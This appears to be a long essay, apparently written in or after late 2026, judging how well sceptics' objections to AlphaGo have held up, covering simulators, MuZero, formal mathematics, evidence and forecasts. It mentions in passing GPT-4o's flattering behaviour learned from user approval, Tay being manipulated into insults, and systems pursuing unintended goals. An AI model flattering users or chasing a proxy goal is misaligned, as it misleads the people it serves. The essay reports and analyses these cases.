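Being unable to explain its moves does not limit a system's skill. AlphaGo beat Lee without being able to give reasons for its moves, and professionals have to work out for themselves why KataGo's moves are strong. The objection that "it cannot explain itself" therefore does not support the claim that such systems are weak.

In an argument about danger, a system's inability to explain itself is more naturally a reason for concern than for comfort. Someone who cannot follow a system's reasons cannot check a decision before acting on it, and has trouble telling whether the system is pursuing the intended goal or one that has coincided with it so far. A mistake in Go loses a game, but Nature's editors were already thinking of financial transactions, where mistakes are more serious.

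The best reply is that people often rely on unexplained judgement. Hosanagar, in *'As machines become more intelligent, they also become unpredictable'*, points out that passengers cannot always know why a pilot pulled the control wheel in turbulence, and patients cannot always know why a doctor decided against a blood test. People trust pilots and doctors largely because of their training and record, and a machine could earn trust in the same way. This is a good answer for many uses, because insisting on a full explanation could mean accepting a less accurate diagnosis in order to get reasons for it.

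A good record, though, is a reliable guide only to the kinds of situations it covers. KataGo had a superb record until the ring attack. People also have long experience of how other people fail, and can question a pilot afterwards, but they have much less experience of how neural networks fail. The reply is therefore weakest for very capable systems in new situations where one failure could be disastrous, which is the case that people worried about general AI have in mind.

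The Utrecht post could instead give a sceptic some reassurance about AlphaGo, but it gives none about language models. People built up their knowledge of Go over thousands of years by putting it into words, correcting one another and teaching their successors. A machine that can do none of this cannot pool what it knows with other machines or discuss a plan, so it lacks much of what has made people powerful. This was a reasonable view of AlphaGo, but language models can put what they know into words and work in teams, and researchers can still only partly read their workings.

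## "It needs a perfect simulator": what the method required of the world

The sceptics' best technical argument was that AlphaGo's training method relied on a perfect simulator, a program that returns the exact result of any action in any situation. AlphaGo could plan ahead and practise against itself because a computer can work out exactly what follows any move in Go. Few problems outside games come with such a simulator. If the method cannot do without one, mastering one board game after another is weak evidence about anything else.

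### Where AlphaGo used the rules

AlphaGo's tree search used the rules of Go to work out the position after each imagined move, list the legal replies and detect the end of the game. Self-play used them to update the board after each move and decide who had won. The search used them far more often. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move over 4.9 million games, which at about 150 moves a game comes to more than a trillion imagined moves. A robot arm making one movement a second would take about 37,000 years to make that many movements.

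An inexact simulator is a problem because its errors build up along a line of moves. If it simulates each move correctly with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that it still has the right position after n moves is pⁿ.

| Accuracy per move | After 10 moves | After 50 moves | After 150 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 22% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 86% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98.5% |

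This calculation overstates the problem in one respect, since many errors make no difference to who is winning. But it also understates it, because a search chooses the lines that look best rather than random ones, and a line may look best only because the simulator is wrong about it. Suppose a program compares 100 lines that all lose, and the simulator has a 1% chance of showing each of them as a win. The chance that at least one looks like a win is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and if one does, the program will pick it. Errors also damage self-play, because a simulator that sometimes left captured stones on the board would train the network to play a slightly different game.

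### Karpathy's seven properties

In his May 2017 post, Andrej Karpathy listed seven properties of Go that AlphaGo benefited from. He then checked whether each applied to a robot in the Amazon Picking Challenge, a contest where robot arms take products from warehouse shelves.

| Property of Go | The picking robot |
|---|---|
| The same moves always lead to the same position | Motors carry out commands imprecisely |
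| Both players see everything | The robot may have to look around for the product |
| Players choose from a list of separate moves | An arm can move in a continuous range of ways |
| A perfect simulator exists | Physics simulators are poor at contact forces |
| A game lasts about 200 moves | A task may take far more steps, depending on what counts as a step |
| Evaluation is clear and fast, so a program can win and lose millions of times | Attempts are slow and expensive, and a failure can damage the robot |
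| Large records of human play exist | Millions of demonstrations rarely exist |

The robot fails on almost every row, and Karpathy thought any successful approach to its task would look very different from AlphaGo. He thought existing algorithms could cope with noise, hidden information and continuous movement, and that long tasks and scarce demonstrations were moderate problems. But he considered the perfect simulator and the quick, clear evaluation critical to AlphaGo's training, and rare in practical applications.

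AlphaGo Zero removed the last row's requirement for human games five months later. If anything, this made Karpathy's two critical properties more important, because a program without those games has to learn everything from practice.

### Contact, hidden cards and badly chosen goals

Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (February 2018) collected similar doubts from several researchers. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student at Berkeley who worked on robot arms, said that all the game results came from "settings where you can perfectly simulate the world". She said simulated physics could give a robot arm a start but missed the details of touching surfaces. A robot would have to learn to screw on a bottle cap partly by handling real bottles.

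Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wrote to the magazine that a true, perfect model of an environment is hugely different from an estimated one that a system has learned, especially when the environment is complex. That December, the roboticist Gregory Stein pointed out in *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World* (2018) that programs that predicted the next frames of a video had trouble after only a few frames, and that a robot planning with such predictions would need hundreds.

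Stein also suggested a way round the need for a perfect simulator. A person trying to leave an unfamiliar building can guess that a bathroom is probably a dead end without imagining the colour of its tiles. Stein and his colleagues built a simulated robot that treated each boundary between explored and unexplored space as a possible "move". It learned to estimate how likely each move was to lead to the goal, and searched over the moves much as AlphaZero does. It reached its goal more quickly than a robot that treated all unexplored space as empty. But the researchers had designed the abstraction by hand for navigation, and it would not help a robot wash dishes.

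Noam Brown, then at Carnegie Mellon University, objected that most strategic situations involve hidden information, while a Go player can see the whole board. His own work showed that a program could overcome this obstacle. In January 2017 Libratus, a poker program he built with Tuomas Sandholm, finished $1.7 million ahead of four professionals after 20 days. Quanta Magazine named StarCraft II, a video game in which players cannot see most of the map, as one that AI still could not win. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached grandmaster level in the game in 2019.

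AlphaStar worked without AlphaGo's search through a tree of imagined moves. Eric Jang, the researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo, described what replaced it on the Dwarkesh Podcast. The developers hold one opponent fixed and train a program by trial and error to beat it. They do this for a whole league of opponents, then train the main program to imitate the choices that worked against each. The method still needs a game that a computer can play over and over.

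Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, called games "a very, very unusual thing", partly because their goals are simple. A Go program only has to win, but a self-driving car has to deliver its passenger, obey the law and weigh risks to people's lives, and somebody has to turn all that into numbers. As a warning, he cited Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft released eight days after the Seoul match and withdrew within a day. He said its goal was to engage people and it learned that racist insults did so best. Microsoft put more of the blame on users who had set out to manipulate it, but on either account engagement, though easy to count, was a poor measure of what the company wanted.

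### MuZero learns a substitute for the rules

DeepMind tested Bengio's distinction directly. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) described MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that searches without access to the rules. Nature published a version in December 2020.

MuZero plans with a learned model, which means a neural network trained to predict the results of actions. Earlier learned models mostly tried to predict the next screen image, and spent much of their capacity on details that made no difference to the game. MuZero's model predicts only three quantities: the reward (the points an action earns immediately), the value (the total it can expect from then on) and the policy (the probability of each next action). It works in three steps:

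1. One network turns the recent board positions or screen images into a long list of numbers, the hidden state.
2. Another takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns the predicted reward and a new hidden state.
3. A third takes any hidden state and returns the policy and the value.

The search follows almost the same rule as AlphaGo's, but it runs each imagined move through the network in step 2 instead of the rules of the game. To judge a line of moves, the program adds up the predicted rewards and the value at the end. In Atari games, it multiplies each of these by 0.997 for every step of delay. Here are two lines in Ms. Pac-Man, with invented numbers.

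| Line | First reward | Second reward | Value afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat the nearest dots | 10 | 10 | 50 | 69.7 |
| Head for the far corner | 0 | 0 | 90 | 89.5 |

The second line earns nothing at once, but the search prefers it because the model predicts a better position afterwards.

To train MuZero, the team gave it a position from recorded play and the next five actions, then compared its predictions with what had happened. The predicted reward had to match the points scored, the predicted value had to match the later results, and the predicted policy had to match the search's choices. The hidden state could take any form that made these three predictions accurate, and didn't have to resemble a Go board.

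MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go with a smaller network. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% on a scale where random play counts as 0% and a human tester as 100%. It beat the previous best program, which did not plan ahead, on 42 of the games.

In Go, errors in MuZero's learned model did not seem to build up enough to spoil longer searches. MuZero trained with about a tenth of a second of search per move, and when the team gave it up to ten seconds, it kept improving as much as AlphaZero did with the exact rules. In Atari games, extra searching stopped helping after about 100 simulations per move, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suspected that the model was less accurate there. The huge difference Bengio described had more or less disappeared in Go but was still visible in games with messier images, though even these were far simpler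 than a kitchen.

### What MuZero still needed

The common claim that MuZero mastered Go without the rules is true only of its planning. It still practised on a program that applied the rules exactly, identified the legal moves in the current position and reported the winner.

It also needed a great deal of practice. The main version used 20 billion frames for each Atari game, which is more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. A version that learned more from old games used 200 million frames, or 39 days of play, which is still a long time to learn one game. Its median score was 731%.

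MuZero also depended on a clear score. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to complete a long series of jumps and climbs before earning any points, and MuZero scored zero. The method didn't cover games with hidden information, such as poker, and the team left random events for future work.

The practice itself does not require a perfect simulator either. In October 2019 OpenAI showed a robot hand that had been trained only in simulation to manipulate a Rubik's cube. The simulator got contact forces wrong, as Finn had said simulators do, so OpenAI randomly varied the friction, the size of the cube and many other quantities so that the real hand would resemble one more variation. An ordinary program worked out which faces to turn, and the network controlled the fingers. Even after the equivalent of some 13,000 years of simulated practice, the hand succeeded only about 60% of the time on moderate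 scrambles and 20% on the hardest.

### Simulators, models, scores and checkers

Go's rules do several jobs at once, which makes it easy to run those jobs together. In other fields they come apart.

| | What it provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect simulator | The exact result of any action | The rules for placing and capturing stones |
| Learned model | A prediction of the result, possibly wrong | MuZero's networks |
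| Scoring rule | A number for how good a result is | +1 for a win, or points in an Atari game |
| Automatic checker | A verdict on whether a finished answer is correct | A program that checks mathematical proofs |

A checker only tests whether an answer is correct, so it does not need to predict anything about the world. A program can check a completed sudoku instantly, though solving one may take a person an hour. Developers can use a checker to score a system, rewarding it whenever its answer passes. Software tests are a weaker kind of checker, because a program can pass every test and still contain a bug.

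A field without a simulator of the physical world can therefore still suit AlphaGo's kind of training if it has a good way to check answers, and mathematics is the clearest example.

### Mathematics with an exact checker

Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Lean also shows exactly what remains to be proved after each step, so within a proof it works as a perfect simulator too. In 2017, mathematics already had the two properties on Karpathy's list that he considered critical.

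In self-play, a Go program's opponent improves along with it, so the practice stays at about the right difficulty. In mathematics, a prover has no opponent, so it has to get its problems from somewhere else. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a DeepMind system, as inspired by AlphaZero. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), a language model produced some 80 million formal training problems for AlphaProof by translating about a million problems from ordinary mathematical writing into Lean. When AlphaProof met an especially hard problem, it trained further on variants of that problem alone.

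At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Together with a separate DeepMind program for geometry, it reached silver-medal standard. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof took up to three days over them, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two systems that have since solved all twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam, a hard American university competition. It also lists Harmonic's Aristotle, which reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad using Monte Carlo tree search, the type of search that AlphaGo used.

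On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's model, Claude, and published it as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day, after four checks:

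1. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the files without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the files was exactly that statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports separate checks on university computers. In one, an independently written checker examined nearly 1.5 million definitions and intermediate results and found no errors.

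Only the first of the four checks depended on human judgement of the mathematics, and no program could have replaced that judgement. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* slightly overstates the case when it describes formal proofs as entirely free of specious reasoning, because a valid proof of a mistranslated problem does not solve the original one.

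The speed of the certification shows how useful a checker is. Alpöge wrote that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. A few days later Rubinstein had a 265-page guide to the proof, but the guide still assumed thirteen of the proof's main ingredients. Mathematicians could accept the result long before anyone could explain it. But a checker doesn't help anyone decide what to try. Alpöge had chosen the two ideas to combine and steered the work towards a promising setting before, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

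### Why AlphaGo's search does not carry over to language

General-purpose language models such as Claude do not normally choose their words with AlphaGo's tree search. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Jang named two features of Go that make the search work. A player has a limited number of legal moves, so the program can return to the same move many times and build up a useful average. The value of a position also has a definite meaning, so a network can learn to estimate it.

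Language has neither feature to the same degree. A model chooses each token from a list of perhaps 100,000, and a line of reasoning may run to thousands of tokens. AlphaGo's rule compares how often the search has visited each move. If the "moves" are sentences, a model will hardly ever write the same one twice. After nine trips it may have nine different sentences with one visit each, so it can't use the visit counts to choose which to explore further. It is also hard to estimate how promising half an argument is. Jang thought the search might favour thoughts that were obviously correct but did not help solve the problem.

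The loss also matters for training. Jang asked his listeners to imagine two equally good Go programs that play 100 games of 300 moves each. One wins 51 because it happened to try a single good move. A method that simply reinforces the winner's moves gets one useful example among 30,000 moves, while AlphaGo Zero's search suggests an improvement on almost every move. Language models mostly train in the first way, by reinforcing whole answers that turned out to be right. Karpathy has compared this to sucking information through a straw.

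It works anyway, given enough attempts. Language models have also learned to try an approach and backtrack when it is failing, in ordinary text and without an explicit tree. Jang did not rule out a return of tree search and thought it suited mathematics better than, say, a business negotiation, because a mathematician can back up and see which paths look good. The sceptics were right that AlphaGo's search would not simply transfer to open-ended problems, but a system could become good at many of those problems without it.

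### How well the argument predicted the order of events

Karpathy later turned his observation into a general rule. His *Verifiability*, which Willison (2025) quoted on 16 November, argues that hand-written software automates what people can specify, while trained networks automate what people can verify. A task is verifiable in his sense if a system can start again after each attempt, make many attempts efficiently and receive an automatic reward for each. He wrote that such tasks, including mathematics and programming, "progress rapidly, including possibly beyond the ability of top experts", while creative and strategic work, and tasks that call for context and common sense, lag behind.

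This keeps the 2017 list's requirement for easy evaluation but relaxes the requirement for a simulator. A system no longer has to know in advance what its actions will do, as long as it can easily find out and start again.

The rule has a good record of predicting the fields in which AI would first surpass the best people. Board games came first, and mathematics has followed. The 2025 version deserves less credit than the 2017 one, because by 2025 the rapid progress in mathematics and programming was obvious. Even the 2017 version was better at predicting which fields would come first than when. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

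Yudkowsky also thought that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Karpathy's condition that each attempt must take little time and few resources narrows that category considerably. Doctors can definitely test whether a drug prevents heart attacks, but each test may take years and thousands of patients.

The rule does much worse at predicting where AI would first become useful. Language models wrote fluent prose, for which no checker exists, while they were still bad at mathematics. On MATH, a set of school competition problems published in 2021, the large models of the time got fewer than 10% right. Language models learned to write fluently from human writing, so the supply of human examples, the last and seemingly least important row of Karpathy's table, mattered most for their breadth.

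### Work that no program can check

Developers have also found substitutes for a checker. One substitute is a learned scoring rule: people compare pairs of answers, a network learns to predict which they will prefer, and the language model is trained to score well with that network. When OpenAI tried this on GPT-3 in 2022, people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to those of the original with 175 billion.

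Unlike the result of a Go game, which is decided by the rules, a learned score has the weakness that Domingos described, since it rewards what people like and not necessarily what is good for them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it was too flattering, and traced the problem partly to training on users' approval.

Even so, progress on uncheckable work has been large. OpenAI's GDPval, a test published in September 2025, asks models to produce work from 44 occupations, such as legal briefs, care plans and sales presentations. Experienced professionals compare each model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. GPT-4o, released in 2024, did at least as well as the expert in about 12% of comparisons, and Claude Opus 4.1 in about 48%. By December 2025 OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2. The assignments are self-contained and have clear instructions,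 so they leave out much of what makes a job difficult, and presentation can sway graders. But the rise is too steep for neat formatting to explain, and Karpathy's rule predicts that such work will lag but not how short the lag might be.

This leaves the sceptics with a narrower claim than the one they made. Nobody has shown that a system can go far beyond the best people at a task by practising alone unless it can easily make many attempts and get a trustworthy score. The picking robot still has trouble with both. Human examples and judgements have often been enough, though, for a system to reach the level of a competent professional. Checkable fields may also seem further ahead partly because their results are easier to measure. When Claude helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a program can confirm the proof overnight, but if a model wrote a better legal brief than any lawyer could, the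 lawyers grading it might not be able to tell.

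## How much one game result can count as evidence

Commentators who said that AlphaGo's win showed nothing about general intelligence were making a claim about evidence, and probability theory gives such claims an exact meaning. An observation is evidence for a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. A ratio of 1 means the observation is not evidence either way, and a ratio below 1 means it is evidence against the hypothesis.

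Here is an illustration with invented numbers. In 2015, someone gives a 20% chance to the hypothesis that learning methods will reach expert level in most fields within twenty years. They think a program has a 40% chance of beating a top Go player by 2016 if the hypothesis is true and a 20% chance if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 2. Out of 100 imaginary worlds, the hypothesis is true in 20, and a program wins in 8 of those. It is false in 80, and a program wins in 16 of those. Once AlphaGo has won, only the 24 worlds with a win are left, and the hypothesis is true in 8 of them, so its probability has risen from 20% to 33%.

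For the win to show nothing, it has to be equally likely whether the hypothesis is true or false. If the chance is 20% either way, a win happens in 4 of the 20 worlds where the hypothesis is true and 16 of the 80 where it is false, and the probability of the hypothesis stays at 20%. Anyone who says the win showed nothing must therefore hold the strong view that a Go win was no more likely in a world where learning methods are about to master most fields than in one where they are about to stall. The claim that the win showed little is much easier to defend. If computers were likely to win at Go soon anyway, with a chance of 35% even when the hypothesis is false, the win raises the hypothesis's probability only from 20% to 22%.

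By the same arithmetic, with the original numbers, the probability would have dropped to 16% if no program had won by 2016. A sceptic who would have taken AlphaGo's defeat in Seoul as a sign that learning methods were overrated has to take its victory as a sign in favour of those methods.

The best argument for a figure like 35% was historical. In *[Link] AlphaGo*, a forum discussion from early 2016, one commenter objected that Yudkowsky's case for taking AlphaGo seriously "proves too much", because people could have made it about earlier games. Researchers had once thought that searching through huge numbers of possibilities was fundamental to intelligence. Programs then mastered draughts and chess by searching, and general AI did not follow. If computers master board games whether or not general AI follows, mastering another one is little evidence that it will. Someone who disagrees has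 to show that AlphaGo won differently from the chess programs.

### One win, several hypotheses

How strong the evidence is depends on the hypothesis. The table shows how the same win changes the probability of four hypotheses. The numbers are again invented, and each hypothesis starts at 20% to make them comparable.

| Hypothesis | Chance of a win if true | Chance if false | Likelihood ratio | 20% becomes |
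|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neural network can learn to judge Go positions about as well as a professional | 60% | 2% | 30 | 88% |
| Computer Go has begun to improve much faster than before | 50% | 5% | 10 | 71% |
| Learning methods will reach expert level in most fields within twenty years | 40% | 20% | 2 | 33% |
| A machine will have general intelligence within ten years | 24% | 20% | 1.2 | 23% |

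The win is strong evidence for the first two hypotheses because it would have been very surprising had they been false. It is weak evidence for the last because a program could easily beat the best Go players decades before general AI arrives. Someone can therefore believe both that AlphaGo was a major discovery about a training method and that it barely changed the outlook for general intelligence.

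A single result can also refute a claim of impossibility. Many researchers had thought that no program could learn a good scoring function for Go, and one working value network was enough to prove them wrong. But it takes many results to show what usually happens, such as how often a method that works on a game will also work in a hospital.

### What forecasters expected

Before AlphaGo, the common estimate was that a program would beat a top professional in about ten years. This had some basis in past progress. Bostrom noted in *Superintelligence* that Go programs had been gaining about one amateur rank a year, and that at this rate they might beat the world champion in about a decade. AlphaGo improved faster than that.

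On 22 December 2015 Metaculus, a site where people forecast events for points, opened Adrian's question *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015). AlphaGo had already beaten Fan Hui in private, but DeepMind did not announce the result until late January. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), the forecast was 30% before the news and 90% afterwards. It stayed below 100% partly because people disagreed about whether the Fan match was official enough to count. The odds rose from 3:7 to 9:1, so the forecasters treated the news as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 21.

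Lee was a much stronger player than Fan, and Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* reported that experts thought he might still win. On the eve of the Seoul match, forecasters on Metaculus and Good Judgment Open gave AlphaGo about a 65% chance. They then became too confident in the program. After AlphaGo won the first two games, 73 people answered Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* and gave him a 25% chance, but he won the fourth game.

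These odds limit how much anyone could have learned from the match in Seoul. The probability of a hypothesis after an observation is at most its earlier probability divided by the probability of the observation. For someone who gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of winning, the match could therefore raise the probability of a hypothesis from 20% to at most 31%, and only if the hypothesis guaranteed the win. An event with a 30% chance could raise it to 67%. The January announcement was potentially much more informative than the match, which was what most of the sceptics were commenting on. A commentator who had already taken account of the January news could reasonably find little new in Lee's defeat without concluding that AlphaGo itself showed little.

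### Winning at Go with human practice

A few weeks after the Seoul match, researchers at Oxford, Yale and the group AI Impacts surveyed 352 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports their forecasts for 32 milestones. Because a program had already beaten Lee, the Go milestone was harder. A program would have to beat the best players after training on only as many games as they had played. According to the survey question, Lee had played about 50,000 games, while AlphaGo had trained on perhaps a hundred million.

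The 42 respondents gave a combined forecast of even odds after 17.6 years, or around 2034. Their answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. Some were asked when the chance would reach 50%, and their median answer was 8.5 years, according to *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (2023), a post from the research group Rethink Priorities. Others were asked for the chance by a fixed date, and the combined figure includes both groups.

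The Rethink Priorities post concluded in February 2023 that the target had not been met, and nobody seems to have announced a program that has met it since. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run used 4.9 million games, about a hundred times as many as the target allows. The expected date for meeting the target moved from 2024 in the first survey to 2032 when AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, according to Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*. In the 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), Go was not among the tasks that respondents expected to take more than ten years.

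The target is less precise than it looks, because professionals also study other people's games. One commenter in the 2016 forum discussion estimated that a professional might know 100,000 of them, while another thought the number was in the tens of thousands. Laboratories also have little reason to attempt it, since a computer can easily generate Go games. Even so, the lack of a success supports Chollet's distinction between skill and efficient learning. AlphaGo's win was strong evidence that machines could become very good at Go, but almost no evidence that they could do so with only as much practice as a human gets.

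The other milestones show how poorly the Go win indicated what would come next.

| Milestone | Even odds, counted from 2016 | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best Go players with human practice | 17.6 years | Apparently not met after ten years |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 9.6 years | Met in 2023, in Alexander's judgement |
| Explain a game-playing program's moves to a layman | 10.2 years | Met in 2022, in Alexander's judgement |
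| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 33.8 years | Two systems have solved all twelve problems of the 2025 competition |

The respondents knew about AlphaGo and still expected AI to learn Go from as few games as a human well before it could do well in the Putnam mathematics competition, but the mathematics came first. In the 2023 survey they expected progress in mathematics sooner, but still expected a solution to a problem as prominent as the Riemann hypothesis to be 27 years away. The Lean community certified Claude and Alpöge's proof of that hypothesis in November 2026, three years after the survey.

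The forecasts were fairly accurate overall. The respondents had expected about 9 of the 32 milestones to be met by February 2023, and by Rethink Priorities' count, 10 had been. Progress was faster than they expected in writing and programming, and slower in games and robotics. Someone who took AlphaGo as a sign that AI would advance mainly in games would have been wrong.

### Why the way AlphaGo won mattered

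The commenter who compared AlphaGo with the chess programs treated the evidence as "a machine won a board game". But people also knew how it had won, which is part of the evidence. In *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?* (March 2016), Nielsen argued that the common reasons for being impressed missed the point. Go may be harder than chess, and the win may have come ten years earlier than expected, but neither fact shows whether the technique will work elsewhere.

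Nielsen judged AlphaGo's importance by comparing it with Deep Blue, whose programmers had built more than 8,000 factors into the formula that scored chess positions. One factor reduced the value of a rook behind its own side's pawn, but reduced it less if the pawn could get out of the way by capturing something. This detail was crucial in one of the games against Kasparov, but it is useless outside chess. AlphaGo had learned from data how to judge positions. Other neural networks had learned to play 49 Atari games and to redraw a photograph in the style of van Gogh. Nielsen therefore saw AlphaGo as the "leading edge" of a broader development, not a revolution in itself.

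He also warned against concluding that general AI was near. People call many different abilities "intuition", and a network that captures one may fail at others. Researchers could fool image-recognition networks with changes too small for a person to see, and AlphaGo had needed far more games than a human learner. The ring attack on KataGo later showed that Go networks can be fooled too.

Nielsen ended by asking whether machines might soon capture the judgement that goes into proofs, stories and good explanations. Language models now produce all three. They were developed differently from AlphaGo, but they are also neural networks that learned patterns nobody could write down, which is the development he was describing. His essay has held up better than most of the sceptical commentary because he asked what else the technique could do.

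Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that when a machine first does something impressive, either AI has advanced more than people thought or the task was easier than they thought. The second explanation is often right, because the first impressive tasks machines manage tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. He thought Deep Blue had mostly shown that a program could play chess without techniques that generalise. He saw AlphaGo more as fairly general techniques applied to Go, so he gave more weight to the first explanation in that case. He added that the method obviously did not scale up to general AI.

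This answer to the objection from chess is good but partial. It shows that AlphaGo was better evidence than Deep Blue about learning methods. How much better depends on how well those methods would work outside games, which nobody knew in 2016.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 AlphaGo Zero revived a long-running debate between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, about "foom", a scenario in which one AI system improves so quickly that it outstrips the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought a better basic design could produce such a jump. Hanson thought progress depended more on accumulated knowledge and on many specialised components from many companies, so no single project was likely to get far ahead in everything at once.

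In a post that MIRI published, Yudkowsky granted that AlphaGo was not a general AI, but he gave three reasons for calling AlphaGo Zero "an element of evidence" for his side.

AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better than its predecessors. However, AlphaGo Master, which began from human games, had already made most of the improvement since the 2016 match in Seoul. Zero's success without human knowledge in Go also doesn't show that such knowledge counts for little elsewhere.

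He also pointed to the program's simplicity, since DeepMind had not needed a market full of specialised components. Hanson's view does predict more components than that, at least for a broad system. But the simplicity that helped DeepMind pull ahead did not help it stay ahead, because a simple design is also easy to copy, and open-source programs soon reproduced the method.

Yudkowsky's third reason was speed. Computer Go had overtaken every professional within two years, without any AI system improving itself, and he admitted that he "lost money betting against the speed of its capability gains". He later recalled that superforecasters, people with the best forecasting records, had given AlphaGo only about a 20% chance of winning. Others checked and found 65% on the forecasting sites, though he said he had meant a smaller group. The speed is his best evidence because it shows that ability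 in one field can jump well above its trend, but it does not show that ability in many fields can jump together, as foom requires.

Hanson replied within days. He said the question was how fast one system could grow relative to everyone else, across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. He argued that computer science had already found many simple tools that outperform people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. He praised AlphaGo Zero as another such tool, but said most practical problems need complicated combinations of tools. He did not see how one more simple tool could be much evidence either way.

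In the discussion that followed, one comment compared this with terrorism. A big attack is evidence that attacks are becoming more frequent, but every quiet day is evidence that they are not, and over the whole period the two may cancel out. By the same reasoning, it is fair to expect anyone who counts AlphaGo Zero as evidence of rapid progress to also count the months in which nothing similar happened.

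Hanson's comparison with sorting works less well, because a sorting program only sorts, while engineers had already used neural networks for images and Atari games. One reader therefore counted AlphaGo Zero as a third or fourth example of a pattern. A tool that keeps working on new kinds of problems is better evidence for broad AI than one that doesn't, even if that evidence is still weak.

Hanson was right that AlphaGo Zero alone should not have changed anyone's view of foom much. A program that masters Go in three days is only slightly more likely if foom is coming than if Go happens to suit self-play. His broader outlook has held up less well. He wrote that at past rates of progress, AI that could do as wide a range of work as the world economy might take centuries, but a single model can now do work from dozens of occupations.

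### No agreed warning sign

Yudkowsky's essay on fire alarms, also published that October, is about what people should do with evidence that is real but inconclusive. It begins with a 1968 experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students sitting alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm works mainly by letting everyone know that everyone else knows there is a fire, so that nobody feels foolish for leaving. He predicts that general AI will have no equivalent, and that people will be able to dispute every sign of it until it exists.

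On this account, AlphaGo might have been a sign that general AI was coming, like smoke under a door, but nobody could be sure. Yudkowsky wrote that if people could watch a thousand Earths, they might find that a computer Go champion reliably comes ten years before general AI. There is only one Earth, so figures like the 40% and 20% in the example above have to come from judgement, and reasonable people can assign different ones.

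Yudkowsky also argues that experts are bad at predicting breakthroughs. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he produced one. These are selected cases, and Yudkowsky concedes that people also say "fifty years" when it really is fifty years, but he argues that a breakthrough feels equally distant to them in both situations.

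The surveys give Yudkowsky some support. Alexander found that ChatGPT met five of the milestones about three months after the 2022 survey, whose respondents had put them four to ten years away. But the 2016 respondents did well over a similar range of tasks, so expert forecasts have some value. Yudkowsky cited the 2016 survey's forecasts of when machines would outdo people at everything. Respondents put this about 45 years away when the question mentioned tasks and about 120 years away when it mentioned occupations, which he took as a sign that they were guessing. One commenter suggested that the second group may have given a later date because they had first answered questions about a series of individual jobs.

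The prediction that people would disagree has held up so far. In the spring of 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* found that the median superforecaster expected one milestone in 2028, while the median member of the public expected it in 2037. It also asked how long a task, measured by the time it takes a person, AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median answers were between three and four hours, and a model had reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed.

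A weakness of the argument is that it could lead readers to dismiss all the signs because each is disputable. Disputable evidence can still have a likelihood ratio well above 1, and one reader objected that a lack of evidence for imminent AI is still weak evidence against it. Yudkowsky advised starting work on safety without waiting for certainty, and that advice depends less on AlphaGo than on how long the work would take.

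### What each side said would change its mind

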